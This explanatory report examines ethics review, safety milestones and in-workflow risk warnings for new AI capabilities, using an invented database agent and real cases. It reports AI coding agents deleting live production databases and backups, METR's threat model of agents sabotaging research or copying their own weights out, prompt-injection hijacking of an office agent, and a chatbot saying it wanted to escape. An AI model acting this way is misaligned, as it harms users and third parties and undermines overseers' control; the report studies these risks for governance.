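# Ethics review, safety milestones and built-in risk education for new AI capabilities: how they would work and what they cost

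## How a new AI capability reaches users, and where it could be stopped

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of tasks. Companies increasingly sell them as agents, which are models that use tools (a web browser, a file system, a login key for another service) to carry out a job over many steps with little supervision. Each time such a system gains an ability, somebody decides who may use it, how soon, and with what protection. A capability release is the step that makes a new ability available to a wider group.

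Three kinds of measure could apply at that step. An ethics review is a structured judgement by people outside the project team on whether the capability should be released, to whom, and on what conditions. A gate is a decision point at which work or release stops unless the developer has met a safety milestone, which is a required safety result such as a safeguard passing a set test. In-workflow risk education is information about danger that users see inside the tool while they set up or run a task. The measures come from separate traditions (research ethics, safety engineering and the study of warnings), and no single author proposed them as a package. They also deal with three questions that have to be answered separately: whether the capability should be released and to whom, whether anyone has shown that it is safe enough, and whether users know what they are handing over.

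### Four routes to the same ability

A new AI capability can reach people without the launch of a new, named model, which is what the word "release" suggests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines the deployment decision a little more broadly, as the release of AI systems as standalone models, applications or services, but this definition still leaves out some of the ways a capability reaches people.

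In an invented case, a software company sells an agent that helps other firms maintain their databases. The agent reads a firm's records and drafts changes to them, and an employee of the firm checks each draft and runs it. Then the agent gains the ability to change and delete records without asking anybody first, in the live database that the business runs on.

This could happen through a new model that writes database commands so much better that the company lets it run them itself. It could also happen through a new tool, such as a connector that links the old model to the live database when it previously had access only to a copy. The company could widen a permission, so that the agent's login key, which used to allow only reading, now allows writing. Or the company could change a default. Perhaps the agent could always delete records but first showed an approval prompt asking the user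 to allow or refuse the action, and an update turns the prompt off unless the customer turns it back on.

The changed default is the easiest of these to overlook, because the model is the same and, strictly speaking, nothing new has become available. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that risks and benefits depend on access as well as availability, and it breaks access down into resourcing, usability and utility. A default belongs under usability. If five customers in a thousand had turned the prompt off in the settings, the update would raise that number to nearly a thousand overnight.

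### What the database agent could do, and to whom

Events similar to the invented case have already happened. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running system. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur who was trying out the tool, said the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives.

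In April 2026, PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays founder Jer Crane's account that the agent deleted the firm's entire live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to its cloud provider. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, puts the outage at 30 hours, though the entry's summary is AI-generated.

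Such a case first harms the user, here the firm that runs the agent, which loses records, working days and possibly customers. It also harms third parties. PocketOS's customers were rental companies, and some of them could not find the bookings of people who had arrived to collect a car. Those people had never heard of the agent and had no say in whether it could delete anything. A third possibility is that an employee with a grudge, or an outsider with a stolen login, misuses the same agent to delete or alter the records on purpose. Alteration may well be worse than deletion, because people notice an empty database within minutes but may not notice a changed account number.

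How much of this anyone can undo depends mostly on arrangements that have nothing to do with the AI. Reports differ on how PocketOS recovered its data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says that the surviving backup was three months old and that staff rebuilt the missing months from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says that the company got its data back two days later. Either way, the recovery came too late to help the people at the rental counter that morning.

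Applied to the database agent, the three measures come apart quite clearly. Ethics reviewers might decide that only firms with separate backups should get the delete function, or that firms holding medical records should not get it at all, however well the agent performs. A gate would hold the function back until the company had shown, say, that the agent deletes nothing outside its task across a large number of trial runs on copied databases, and that a customer can reverse any deletion. Risk education would tell the person connecting the agent, at the moment of connecting it, that this key can erase every booking the firm has. The aim there is to prevent blind automation: handing a task to an AI, or approving its actions, without judging what could go wrong. (Whether people read such messages once they have seen fifty of them is another matter.)

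### From training to later changes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of an AI system into six steps, from data collection to updates after deployment, and notes that they overlap in practice. This section uses a slightly different division into training, internal deployment, limited release, general release and later changes, which makes it easier to see who can get hurt and what can still be reversed.

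The model acquires its abilities during training. Pre-training on huge data sets takes weeks or months, and developers then refine the model in a second round of training, alternating between adjustments and tests. No customer has used the model yet. The database agent practises on copies, and wiping one sets the work back only a few minutes. Nearly everything is still reversible, and the developer can even decide not to start training. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) sets out a blueprint for Google DeepMind that includes a risk assessment before training starts and more tests during training, before deployment and afterwards. But training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and someone can steal the file that contains them.

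Internal deployment is when a developer's own staff and systems use a model before outsiders have it. This period can be long. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and that a developer may never release a model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them (*AI Behind Closed Doors*).

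*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how, at this stage, a model often runs inside the company with fewer safeguards than customers will get, sometimes in a "helpful-only" version built to comply with any request. It may also have permissions that no customer's copy would have, such as writing to the company's code or starting new training runs. Staff can rewrite its standing instructions, so an employee could point it at a harmful goal, either deliberately or through a badly worded prompt.

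The first live database that the database agent can damage is therefore probably the developer's own, which holds customers' accounts. This exposes third parties before any customer has switched the new function on. At this stage the developer knows everyone who is using the agent and can switch it off immediately, but it can restore only the records that its backups contain.

In a limited release, selected outsiders get access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group who use the model through the developer's own servers, because the developer can then update or shut down every running copy with little disruption. Any flaw also hurts fewer people than it would after a wider release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes how OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over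 nine months in 2019, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms between releases. She also describes a case where a limited release failed. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

General release means availability to ordinary customers or the public. The agent then runs in firms the developer knows nothing about, some with good backups and some with none, and those firms deal with too many third parties to count. How much the developer can undo depends on the form of the release. If it hosts the model, it can still patch the agent or restore the approval prompt for everyone at once. It can also withdraw the function entirely, but that would disrupt customers who have built their routines around it.

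Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that safeguards are easier to remove from such models and that people can run them where no one is monitoring. If the database agent learned in training to stop before a mass deletion, someone who downloaded the weights could retrain it not to stop, and the developer could not later fix that copy. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives priority to worst-case tests before the weights are published, including tests in which the testers deliberately retrain the model to do harm.

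After launch, developers continue to fine-tune the model and connect it to new sources of data, with no natural end point. Wider permissions and changed defaults mostly arrive at this stage, in ordinary product updates. These changes are technically the easiest to reverse, because a company can restore a default in minutes, though that does not recover records deleted in the meantime. This is also the stage most likely to lack a check, because a review process triggered by a new model will not be triggered by a new setting.

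### Why a check at general release comes too late

Many developers' safety policies have focused on testing models just before public release. In January 2025, METR, an organisation that itself evaluates advanced AI models, argued against relying on this approach in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

Cars are crash-tested and toys are checked for choking hazards before sale, which is the right time because the main danger is to the buyer. METR argues that a powerful AI model can put outsiders at risk even if the company only stores it or uses it in-house, in three ways. Thieves could steal the weights and use the model themselves. Employees could misuse it, for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model, working as an agent, could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights off the company's machines, and this could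 begin as early as training. Testing a model only just before release could therefore be too late to prevent these harms.

METR's footnote on reversibility is perhaps its most useful point for deciding where a check belongs. A developer can end the danger from outside users by taking a model off its public service, and the danger from internal use by stopping that use. On this view, training is the hardest of the three steps to reverse, though it looks the most harmless, because the trained weights still exist after training stops and someone can still steal them.

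METR considers tests before release probably necessary but insufficient. It asks developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and, at the very least, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also wants tighter security around the weights, monitoring of internal use, public disclosure of how developers make these decisions, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

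METR relied on reasoning and analogy, and cited no incident in which a model had done damage before release. The part about agents has since gained support, as Anthropic has reported a few dozen significant incidents during its own internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The theft argument is strongest for models that could help build weapons or break into computer systems. It hardly applies to the database agent, because the ability to delete bookings isn't worth stealing. The arguments about misuse by staff and unintended actions apply almost unchanged, since both require only an agent with write access and a database that matters to someone. Where the new ability comes from giving an old model wider permission, training adds no new danger, and the risk begins when somebody first switches the permission on against live data. So the sensible place for a check is before the first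 use that can hurt anyone, which will usually come well before the first sale.

Moving every check earlier is difficult because tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a system behaves in real use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evaluation gap". Developers learn about that behavior partly through internal deployment, so a check strict enough to prevent all internal use would also cut off the evidence needed to pass it. This is a reason to use several smaller checks, with the agent moving from copied data to a few reversible tasks on live data and only then to wider use. Risk education can start at the same early point, because the developer's engineers are users too, and they work with the fewest safeguards.

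Outsiders can do little to enforce any of this at the internal stage. Customers and journalists notice when a public product malfunctions, but they don't see internal use, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they do. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Pistillo considers it still an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment. A wiped booking system falls far short of a catastrophe as the Californian law defines it, so an early check on a capability like the database agent's will mostly depend on whether the developer chooses to have one.

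## How an ethics review before release could be designed

Suppose the company in the invented case runs a safety evaluation, a test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. It tries its database agent on copied databases before giving it access to live ones, and in 3 of 2,000 trial jobs the agent deletes records it wasn't asked to touch. At that rate, a customer who gives the agent ten jobs a day would lose records by mistake about once every two months.

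Running another 2,000 trials would make the number more precise, but the company would still have to decide whether it is acceptable. That depends on who saves money by using the agent, whose records disappear, whether those people agreed to the risk, and whether anyone can get the records back. Ethics reviewers weigh these factors. They also consider questions the trial doesn't address, such as whether small firms end up with worse protection than large ones, whether a customer's staff will forget how to repair the database themselves, and what a dishonest employee could do with the agent. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists the need to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and how much fairness is enough, among the reasons AI risk is so hard to assess.

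### Three models a developer could copy

The oldest model is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human beings before it begins. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, trace the American boards to the Belmont Report of 1979, which responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, where government doctors left hundreds of Black men untreated for decades. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2014) requires at least five members with varying backgrounds. For research under the Department of Energy, one member must have no other tie to the institution, and nobody may help review a project in which they have a conflicting interest (FindLaw, *IRB membership*).

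Under the Food and Drug Administration's rules (*IRB Functions and Operations*, Code of Federal Regulations), these boards can approve a study, require changes to it or refuse it. Hospital or university officials may still stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't.

A developer that copied this model unchanged would leave some risks unreviewed. Under the same rules, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. Many boards also decline to review AI projects because the projects have no human subjects. Such a board would consider the risks to employees who test the database agent, but not to the people whose bookings it deletes.

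Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover the risks to society that IRBs leave out. An AI grant programme at the university releases no money until researchers have completed the review. Researchers submit a statement of risks with their grant application. The programme first judges the applications on merit and forwards only those it wants to fund, so the panel doesn't review projects that won't go ahead. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knows its broad field and one with a different perspective. Each writes comments and scores their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see only the comments.

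The panel then meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. It clears some and asks the other teams to respond. The panel's chairs handle this exchange, because the first comments are anonymous and the panellists may be the applicants' colleagues. The researchers attach their replies, including any commitments, to the statement, and the panel sends its recommendation to the grant programme. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks.

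Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for AI, told the US National Science Foundation that the review had covered more than 160 proposals by November 2024. Several major tech companies use it as a model, according to Stanford University's *Bringing Ethics into Grant Applications* (2023). The feature most worth copying is probably the condition that a team must complete the review before it gets something it wants. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies might use staff positions as this incentive, but for a new capability, permission to release it would be enough.

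Schuett and colleagues list the choices a company has to make when it sets up an ethics board: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and what money and information it gets. Overseeing releases is only one of six jobs they consider for such a board (another is hearing whistleblowers). They don't think that one design suits every company, and they see a board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates what others already do. But if other teams start to rely on the board's work, they may assess risks less thoroughly themselves.

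### From the trigger to the written decision

A review should start when an update changes what the system can do or whom it can affect, rather than when a new model launches. Most updates to the database agent would not need a review, but one might be required whenever an update lets the agent take an action that nobody can undo, removes the need for a person to approve an action, or opens the function to a new group of customers.

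*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* describes how Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020, sorted its cases in stages. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethics issues. In one branch of the programme, staff then checked whether proposals that raised no immediate issue needed a full screening. Two or more outside experts did the screening, and serious or complex cases went on to a deeper assessment. A developer could use a similar process, but the checklist is a weak spot because the people who fill it in have a deadline. Somebody outside the team should also read the update notes.

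Two IRB rules about changes to approved studies would be useful for the agent. Under the first, researchers may not change a study without the board's agreement unless subjects face an immediate hazard. Similarly, the company could turn the approval prompt back on at once without asking anyone, but turning it off would go to the panel. Under the second, one experienced reviewer can approve a minor change, but only the full board can refuse one. A single reviewer could likewise clear small changes to the agent within a day and pass doubtful ones to the panel.

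The team's submission can be short, but it has to name harms. Research funders tend to ask applicants about public benefit, and *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that this gives them little incentive to mention anything negative. At Stanford, early statements did name risks but then argued that they were unlikely, so the organisers added a second part. Researchers now describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and then state the principles their field should follow and the design decisions that put those principles into practice. The later template also prompts them to consider whose interests the project excludes and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions.

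For a capability release, the panel would also need the evaluation results, including the failures, and a plain account of which actions a customer can undo. The panel shouldn't depend on management for all of this, and a right to question engineers directly would help. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might withhold information, deliver it late or hide it in long documents. They advise boards to get to know a few trusted employees and to cross-check important information.

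The review panel can sit inside or outside the company. Internal ethics committees are an established pattern in industry, and *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) lists Adobe and Sony among its examples. Employees know where to find information, but management can disband their committee, and they have little protection if they argue for an unwelcome decision. An outside board, set up as a separate legal body with a contract, is more independent and can hold the company to the board's decisions. But it takes longer to learn how the company works, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept one.

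A mixed panel of employees and outsiders is close to the IRB model. For the database agent, it might consist of a database engineer from another team, a lawyer, an ethicist, the owner of a small firm, and someone from a consumer organisation to represent the people whose records the customers hold. The consumer representative is easy to leave out, and Bernstein and colleagues concede that the absence of community members is an obvious limitation of their own process. The panel must also be able to meet at short notice. The ethics board of Axon, which makes police equipment, had two official meetings a year, and product teams will not wait that long for a review.

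The panel then approves the release, approves it with conditions, sends it back for more work, or refuses it. The conditions probably provide most of the value, so they have to be specific enough for someone to check. Stanford HAI gives the example of a team that builds a decision aid for doctors and adopts the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" their judgement. Panellists might find the principle insufficient on its own and ask how the design reflects it. In a real case, the Stanford panel asked the makers of an AI tutor whether schools could use it to replace teachers, and the team committed to designing the system on the assumption that a teacher is in the room.

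How much power to give the panel is a separate choice. If it only advises, management can ignore it, though members can publish their view or resign, as nine of Axon's eleven did in 2022. If it can delay, the release waits until the panel has finished, even when someone else makes the final decision. Stanford's review works this way, with the grant programme making the final decision. If the panel has a veto, it can stop the release. As of 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one company ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, and its decisions concerned content on Facebook and Instagram. Even if a contract binds the company to the panel's decisions, the company can break it and pay the penalty.

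For most developers, the realistic choice may be to give the panel the power to delay a release and let the directors override a refusal only by a recorded vote. One variant would require the directors to reach the same majority as the panel did. This takes little control away from the company but makes named people responsible for the decision. The company also has to decide what happens when the panel cannot agree. A deadlock stops the release if the panel's approval is required, but lets it through if the panel can only object.

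A team should learn why the panel refused its release and get a chance to answer. IRBs must give their reasons in writing and let the researcher respond, but they don't have to offer an appeal to another body. Middle Tennessee State University's *Appealing IRB Decision* tells researchers that the board's decisions are final and that they must not take a refusal to university officials. A developer could allow an appeal to a second panel, but an appeal to the executive in charge of the product would defeat the purpose of the review. People affected by a release can't contest an approval they have never heard of, so perhaps a dissenting panellist should be able to appeal an approval to the second panel.

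The written record should include the team's statement, the evidence, the decision with its reasons, and the name of the person responsible for each condition. Later reviewers need this record to notice changes. IRBs review each study again at least once a year, or more often if the risk is high, and they can suspend a study after unexpected serious harm. A year is a long time for a software product, so it would make more sense to reopen the case whenever the company swaps the underlying model, widens a permission, changes a default or breaks a condition, and after any serious incident.

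### When to hold the review

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Reviewers in a release process likewise lose influence as they learn more about a capability's effects.

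Before training or funding, a panel can still ask whether the company should build the system at all. Stanford placed its review at this stage because researchers have not yet fixed their data, partners and methods. Research proposals have a stated aim, but nobody knows before training that a general-purpose model will later maintain databases for car rental firms, so a panel could offer little beyond generalities. If a new ability comes from giving an existing model wider permissions, the model has already been trained and it is too late for a review at this stage.

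When specifying the product, the company writes down what the function will do, for whom and with which default settings. The panel already knows that the agent will delete records without asking, but not yet how often it makes mistakes. Changing the design at this point takes only a few meetings. The team could agree, for instance, to keep deleted records in a recovery bin for 30 days.

After the safety evaluation, the panel can examine what the three failures have in common. It can still limit who gets the function and in what order, but requiring a different design would now mean discarding months of work.

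Just before launch, the panel knows nearly everything that anyone can know in advance, including the price and the advertising. But by then the sales staff have promised dates to customers, so the panel can realistically do little more than postpone the launch or add a warning. Ethics review at AI conferences has the same weakness, because it happens after the researchers have done the work. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) recounts that NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, accepted several papers conditionally in 2021 and rejected one on ethical grounds.

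The usual solution to the dilemma is to review twice, at specification and again after the safety evaluation. At specification, the panel influences the design and tells the team what evidence it will want. After the evaluation, it checks that evidence before the company's own staff use the function on live data. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that research on human subjects should keep its prior review and add a retrospective one, partly because some researchers now treat approval as a box to tick. A developer could likewise hold a review some months after release to compare the harms the team predicted with those that occurred.

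If each of the two reviews takes the one to two weeks that Stanford reports, the project spends two to four weeks in review, although engineers can keep working during part of that time. Reviewing twice also roughly doubles the reviewers' hours, and qualified reviewers are scarce. A team that has spent six months building what the panel approved will treat the approval as a promise, and the panel will find it harder to refuse the second time. New members would feel freer to refuse, but they would have to learn the case from scratch.

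### The database agent before the panel

In the invented case, the panel first sees the agent at specification. The team's statement says that customers will save several hours a week and that accidental deletion is unlikely. The panel sends it back, asking for the recovery bin and for a log of every change that the agent itself cannot edit. Three months later the team returns with both, and with the result of 3 failures in 2,000 jobs. All three followed a vague instruction such as "clean up old accounts". The panel's completed form might look like this:

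| Question | The panel's entry |
|---|---|
| What triggered the review? | The agent will change and delete live records without an approval prompt. |
| Who gains? | Customers save staff time, and the company can charge more. |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly people whose bookings, orders or appointments are in a customer's database. They gain little. |
| Who consents? | The customer's administrator does. The people in the records do not, and nobody could practically ask them all. |
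| Is it fair? | Large firms usually have separate backups and staff who can restore them. Many small firms have neither. |
| Does it create dependence? | After a year, a customer may have nobody left who can repair the database by hand. |
| How could someone misuse it? | An employee could have the agent alter account numbers and then blame the agent. |
| Decision | Approve with conditions, by four votes to one. |

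The conditions follow from the entries:

- The function stays off until a customer's administrator turns it on for a particular database.
- The agent still shows an approval prompt when an instruction is vague, or when it is about to delete more than 100 records.
- The log keeps the old value of every altered record and the name of the person who gave the instruction.
- Customers must have a separate backup and must have restored it successfully within the past three months.
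- Twice a year, customers practise a repair without the agent.
- Hospitals and clinics don't get the function during the first six months.
- The company's own staff use it first, on internal records that contain no customer data, followed by 20 customers for a month.

The panel members argue over the backup condition because it protects people who deal with small firms but also shuts out many of those firms, which might need the help most. The panel therefore asks the company to offer them a backup service at cost. The member who voted against the release objects that the people in the records still have no say. The others reply that getting consent from all of them is impossible, and that the company instead owes them a rule that customers must tell a person within a day of losing their record. She is not persuaded, and the panel records her reasons.

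### Objections and replies

Reasonable people disagree about ethics, so letting five of them hold up a product may seem arbitrary. Some of the researchers whom Bernstein and colleagues interviewed, mainly engineers, had a similar worry, and one feared a funding score that mixed scientific merit with "societal good". The Stanford organisers would answer with a panel of respected people from many fields and with published principles. A more practical reply is that panellists can agree on a condition for release without agreeing on an ethical theory. For example, almost any ethical view supports the rule that a firm without a backup shouldn't get an agent that deletes records. This reply is weaker when the panel wants to refuse release outright, and the organisers admit they don't know how much mitigation is enough. They also don't yet know whether two panels would raise the same concerns about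 the same proposal.

Reviewers may also come to serve the company's interests if it appoints them, pays them and decides what they see. Schuett and colleagues suggest several protections. A separate committee could choose the first members, who would then choose their successors, and nobody could remove a member for what they decided. Funding could come through a trust that the company pays years in advance, as Meta does for its Oversight Board, which had a budget of $20 million a year. These protections don't oblige a company to keep its panel. Even an IRB can disband, but it must report this within 30 days. A developer could similarly promise to announce publicly if it disbands its panel.

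A panel of philosophers and lawyers can't judge whether a recovery bin restores a database. IRBs deal with this by inviting specialists who advise but don't vote. Panels will still ask some misguided questions, so it matters that they listen to the answers. One Stanford panel asked a team that studied sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researchers explained that being close to an ice sheet doesn't make a community's sea level change more, and the panel dropped the point.

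Delay is a drawback of review, and most of the Stanford interviewees said a heavier process would have kept them from taking part. To reduce delay, staff could screen proposals first. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that this could halve the number that reach the professors, since many carry no substantial risk. A developer could also exempt urgent security fixes and changes that only add protection, though risky cases would still face some delay.

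Companies may also use a panel mainly to look responsible, which critics call ethics washing. The best protection is probably for the company to publish the panel's decisions and conditions, and to say when it overrides them. Publishing them would also put pressure on the panel. A medical researcher in the Stanford interviews said that an IRB would be in real trouble if it approved too many harmful experiments, but that the Stanford panel faced no such consequences, and doubted how much authority the panel should have without them. Panellists who sign their decisions would at least share the blame if an agent they approved wiped a booking system.

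## What ethics reviews have changed, and how they were bypassed

In its first year, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review handled 41 grant proposals, six for large projects and 35 for small "seed" grants. Bernstein and colleagues report that the panel asked all six teams with large projects and ten of the seed teams to respond to its concerns, and that three of the seed teams went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal, so any effect the review had must lie in how the projects changed.

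### What changed at Stanford

The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, possible misuse, and data that left some people out. One team from medicine and electrical engineering wanted to measure stress at work with noninvasive sensors. In its statement, the team acknowledged that repressive governments and oppressive employers could use the technology for surveillance, but offered only a general promise to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The team's first answer explained how it would protect the data but ignored what might happen once the technology went on sale. The team then promised to explain the privacy features and their importance in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted.

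This is a modest change. Other researchers may copy the features, but an employer who buys a stress sensor doesn't have to follow a paper. A second team, which worked on remote sensing (observing the ground from satellites or aircraft), argued that its work added little risk because authoritarian states could already collect the data they needed for mass surveillance. The panellists objected that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it, but they cleared the project without asking for a reply.

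Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey afterwards, and 58% of them felt that the review had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among those whom the panel had asked to respond. Since the panel asked this of only ten seed projects, about half of the researchers whose projects it cleared at once must also have reported an influence. Writing the statement may have made them rethink something before any panellist read it, or they may have answered generously because they had just received a grant.

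The survey can't separate these explanations. Twelve projects didn't respond, and if the review changed nothing in any of them, the share of projects it influenced falls to roughly 40%. Bernstein and colleagues also concede that they don't know how much the researchers cared about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied to the programme because it included the review.

Self-reports also can't show whether the changes prevented any harm. To find out, someone would have to compare reviewed projects with similar unreviewed ones, or check years later whether the teams kept their promises. The organisers planned to revisit each project in its yearly grant report, which could partly answer this. The review has continued and has since covered many more proposals, but that doesn't show what it achieved.

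### What changed at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS conference asked ethical questions only about finished papers. In 2020 it required every author to discuss the work's possible benefits and harms to society, and it let reviewers flag papers for ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* reports that 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of these papers and accepted seven on condition that their authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data sets.

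The 13 papers were a tiny share of those submitted, so 11 out of 13 is less strict than it sounds, and the conference did not reject papers over the impact statement alone. Of the two conditions, removing a data set has the greater effect because it changes what other people can use, whereas revising the impact section changes only the description of finished work.

It is also unclear how much the statements contributed. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that official information about ethics-related rejections is limited, and says only that the statements plausibly affected which papers reviewers flagged. The organisers then replaced the separate section with a checklist that still covers negative impacts, as *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) recounts. A checklist takes authors less time, but it probably also gives outsiders less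 text from which to judge whether anyone considered those impacts.

### Reviews inside Microsoft and Google

Under Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme, a product team must submit its system for review if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. On this wording, an agent that deletes car rental bookings might not need review. In practice, the programme seems to cover more than this. Microsoft put its office agent, Copilot Cowork, through the process because of what the agent can do by itself.

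Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts over 1,900 submissions since 2019, more than 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. In the same twelve months, Microsoft also carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. To handle this volume, employees answer a few factual questions and software directs them to the requirements that apply.

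Microsoft describes some of the results in three case studies, one on Cowork from the 2026 report and two from its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

| Product | Risk | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars | Hidden instructions in a document or web page could hijack the agent | The user must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless the original instruction already allowed it |
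| Copilot Voice, a spoken assistant | The system could imitate a real person's voice | A filter blocks speech that differs too much from the voices on offer |
| Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiology report | The draft could contradict the radiologist's findings | The feature is off by default, and a radiologist must sign off each draft before it enters the patient's record |

These are documented changes to actual products, which most ethics processes lack. It is less certain how far the review caused them. Microsoft states that the radiology team added protections to meet requirements from the Sensitive Uses staff, but the Cowork product team might have added an approval prompt anyway.

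The exception in the Cowork rule would also matter a great deal for the database agent, because the vague instructions that led to its failures in testing could count as permission to delete.

Microsoft breaks down the programme's cases by type and industry but not by decision, so the refusal rate can't be calculated from its figures. The company has apparently declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to its own claim, reported in May 2023 by Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

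Google has a body with more explicit power. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, that approves model releases. Other reviewers handle the many applications built on those models. Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of parent company Alphabet's board, which only makes recommendations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.)

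Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists another internal group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates research and projects against the company's AI principles. Two executives, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King, chair the council.

None of this evidence documents an ethics review that can stop a release independently of a safety review. Google's launch reviews examine safety protections and broader responsibility standards together. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review ends in requirements, which can presumably delay a product that fails to meet them. But Microsoft's explicit commitment to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce is part of a separate framework for dangerous model capabilities. Microsoft describes this commitment in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*,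 where companies report how they manage AI risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI may divide these powers differently, so the finding doesn't extend to them.

A company can also move the people who do such work to another part of the organisation. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported that Google was transferring an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which brought them closer to the company's lobbyists. Some people at Google worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that the team's work includes assessing Gemini models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and relays assurances from King about the team's access and headcount.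 It is too early to tell whether the move has changed any decision.

### Three ways around a review

A company can close its ethics panel. In late March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of outsiders who would advise it on AI ethics. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council in early April. The dispute was over its membership, and the council never reviewed a product. It also had no authority over launches, so closing it did not delay any.

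Microsoft says that it and OpenAI established the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review advanced models before their "first release or downstream deployment", and that they used this process for GPT-4. But in April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without their knowledge or the board's clearance. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which reports on The New Yorker's investigation.

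The evidence that the test took place is older and stronger than the evidence that Microsoft bypassed the board. Fortune (2023) had already reported that users in India appeared to have used the chatbot months before it became famous. Futurism found that by late November 2022, more than two months before the Western launch, testers were describing its odd behaviour on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum. A Microsoft spokesperson then seemed to confirm the earlier testing. The claim that the board had not cleared the test rests on The New Yorker's interviews and documents.

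Microsoft's account and the magazine's can both be true. The board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian trial but before the public launch, if the people in charge regarded the trial as a test rather than a release. This is a guess, but any review required only before a "release" has this gap. The company with the database agent could switch on deletion for twenty customers, call it a beta test, and hold the ethics review three months later.

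The trial could have given the board useful evidence. In February 2023 the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine, and Microsoft then limited its responses. Semafor criticised the company for not initially revealing that it had tested the chatbot in India or what it had learned there. *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against putting the model into Bing too early. Microsoft launched the chatbot despite having heard its partner's objections and its testers' complaints.

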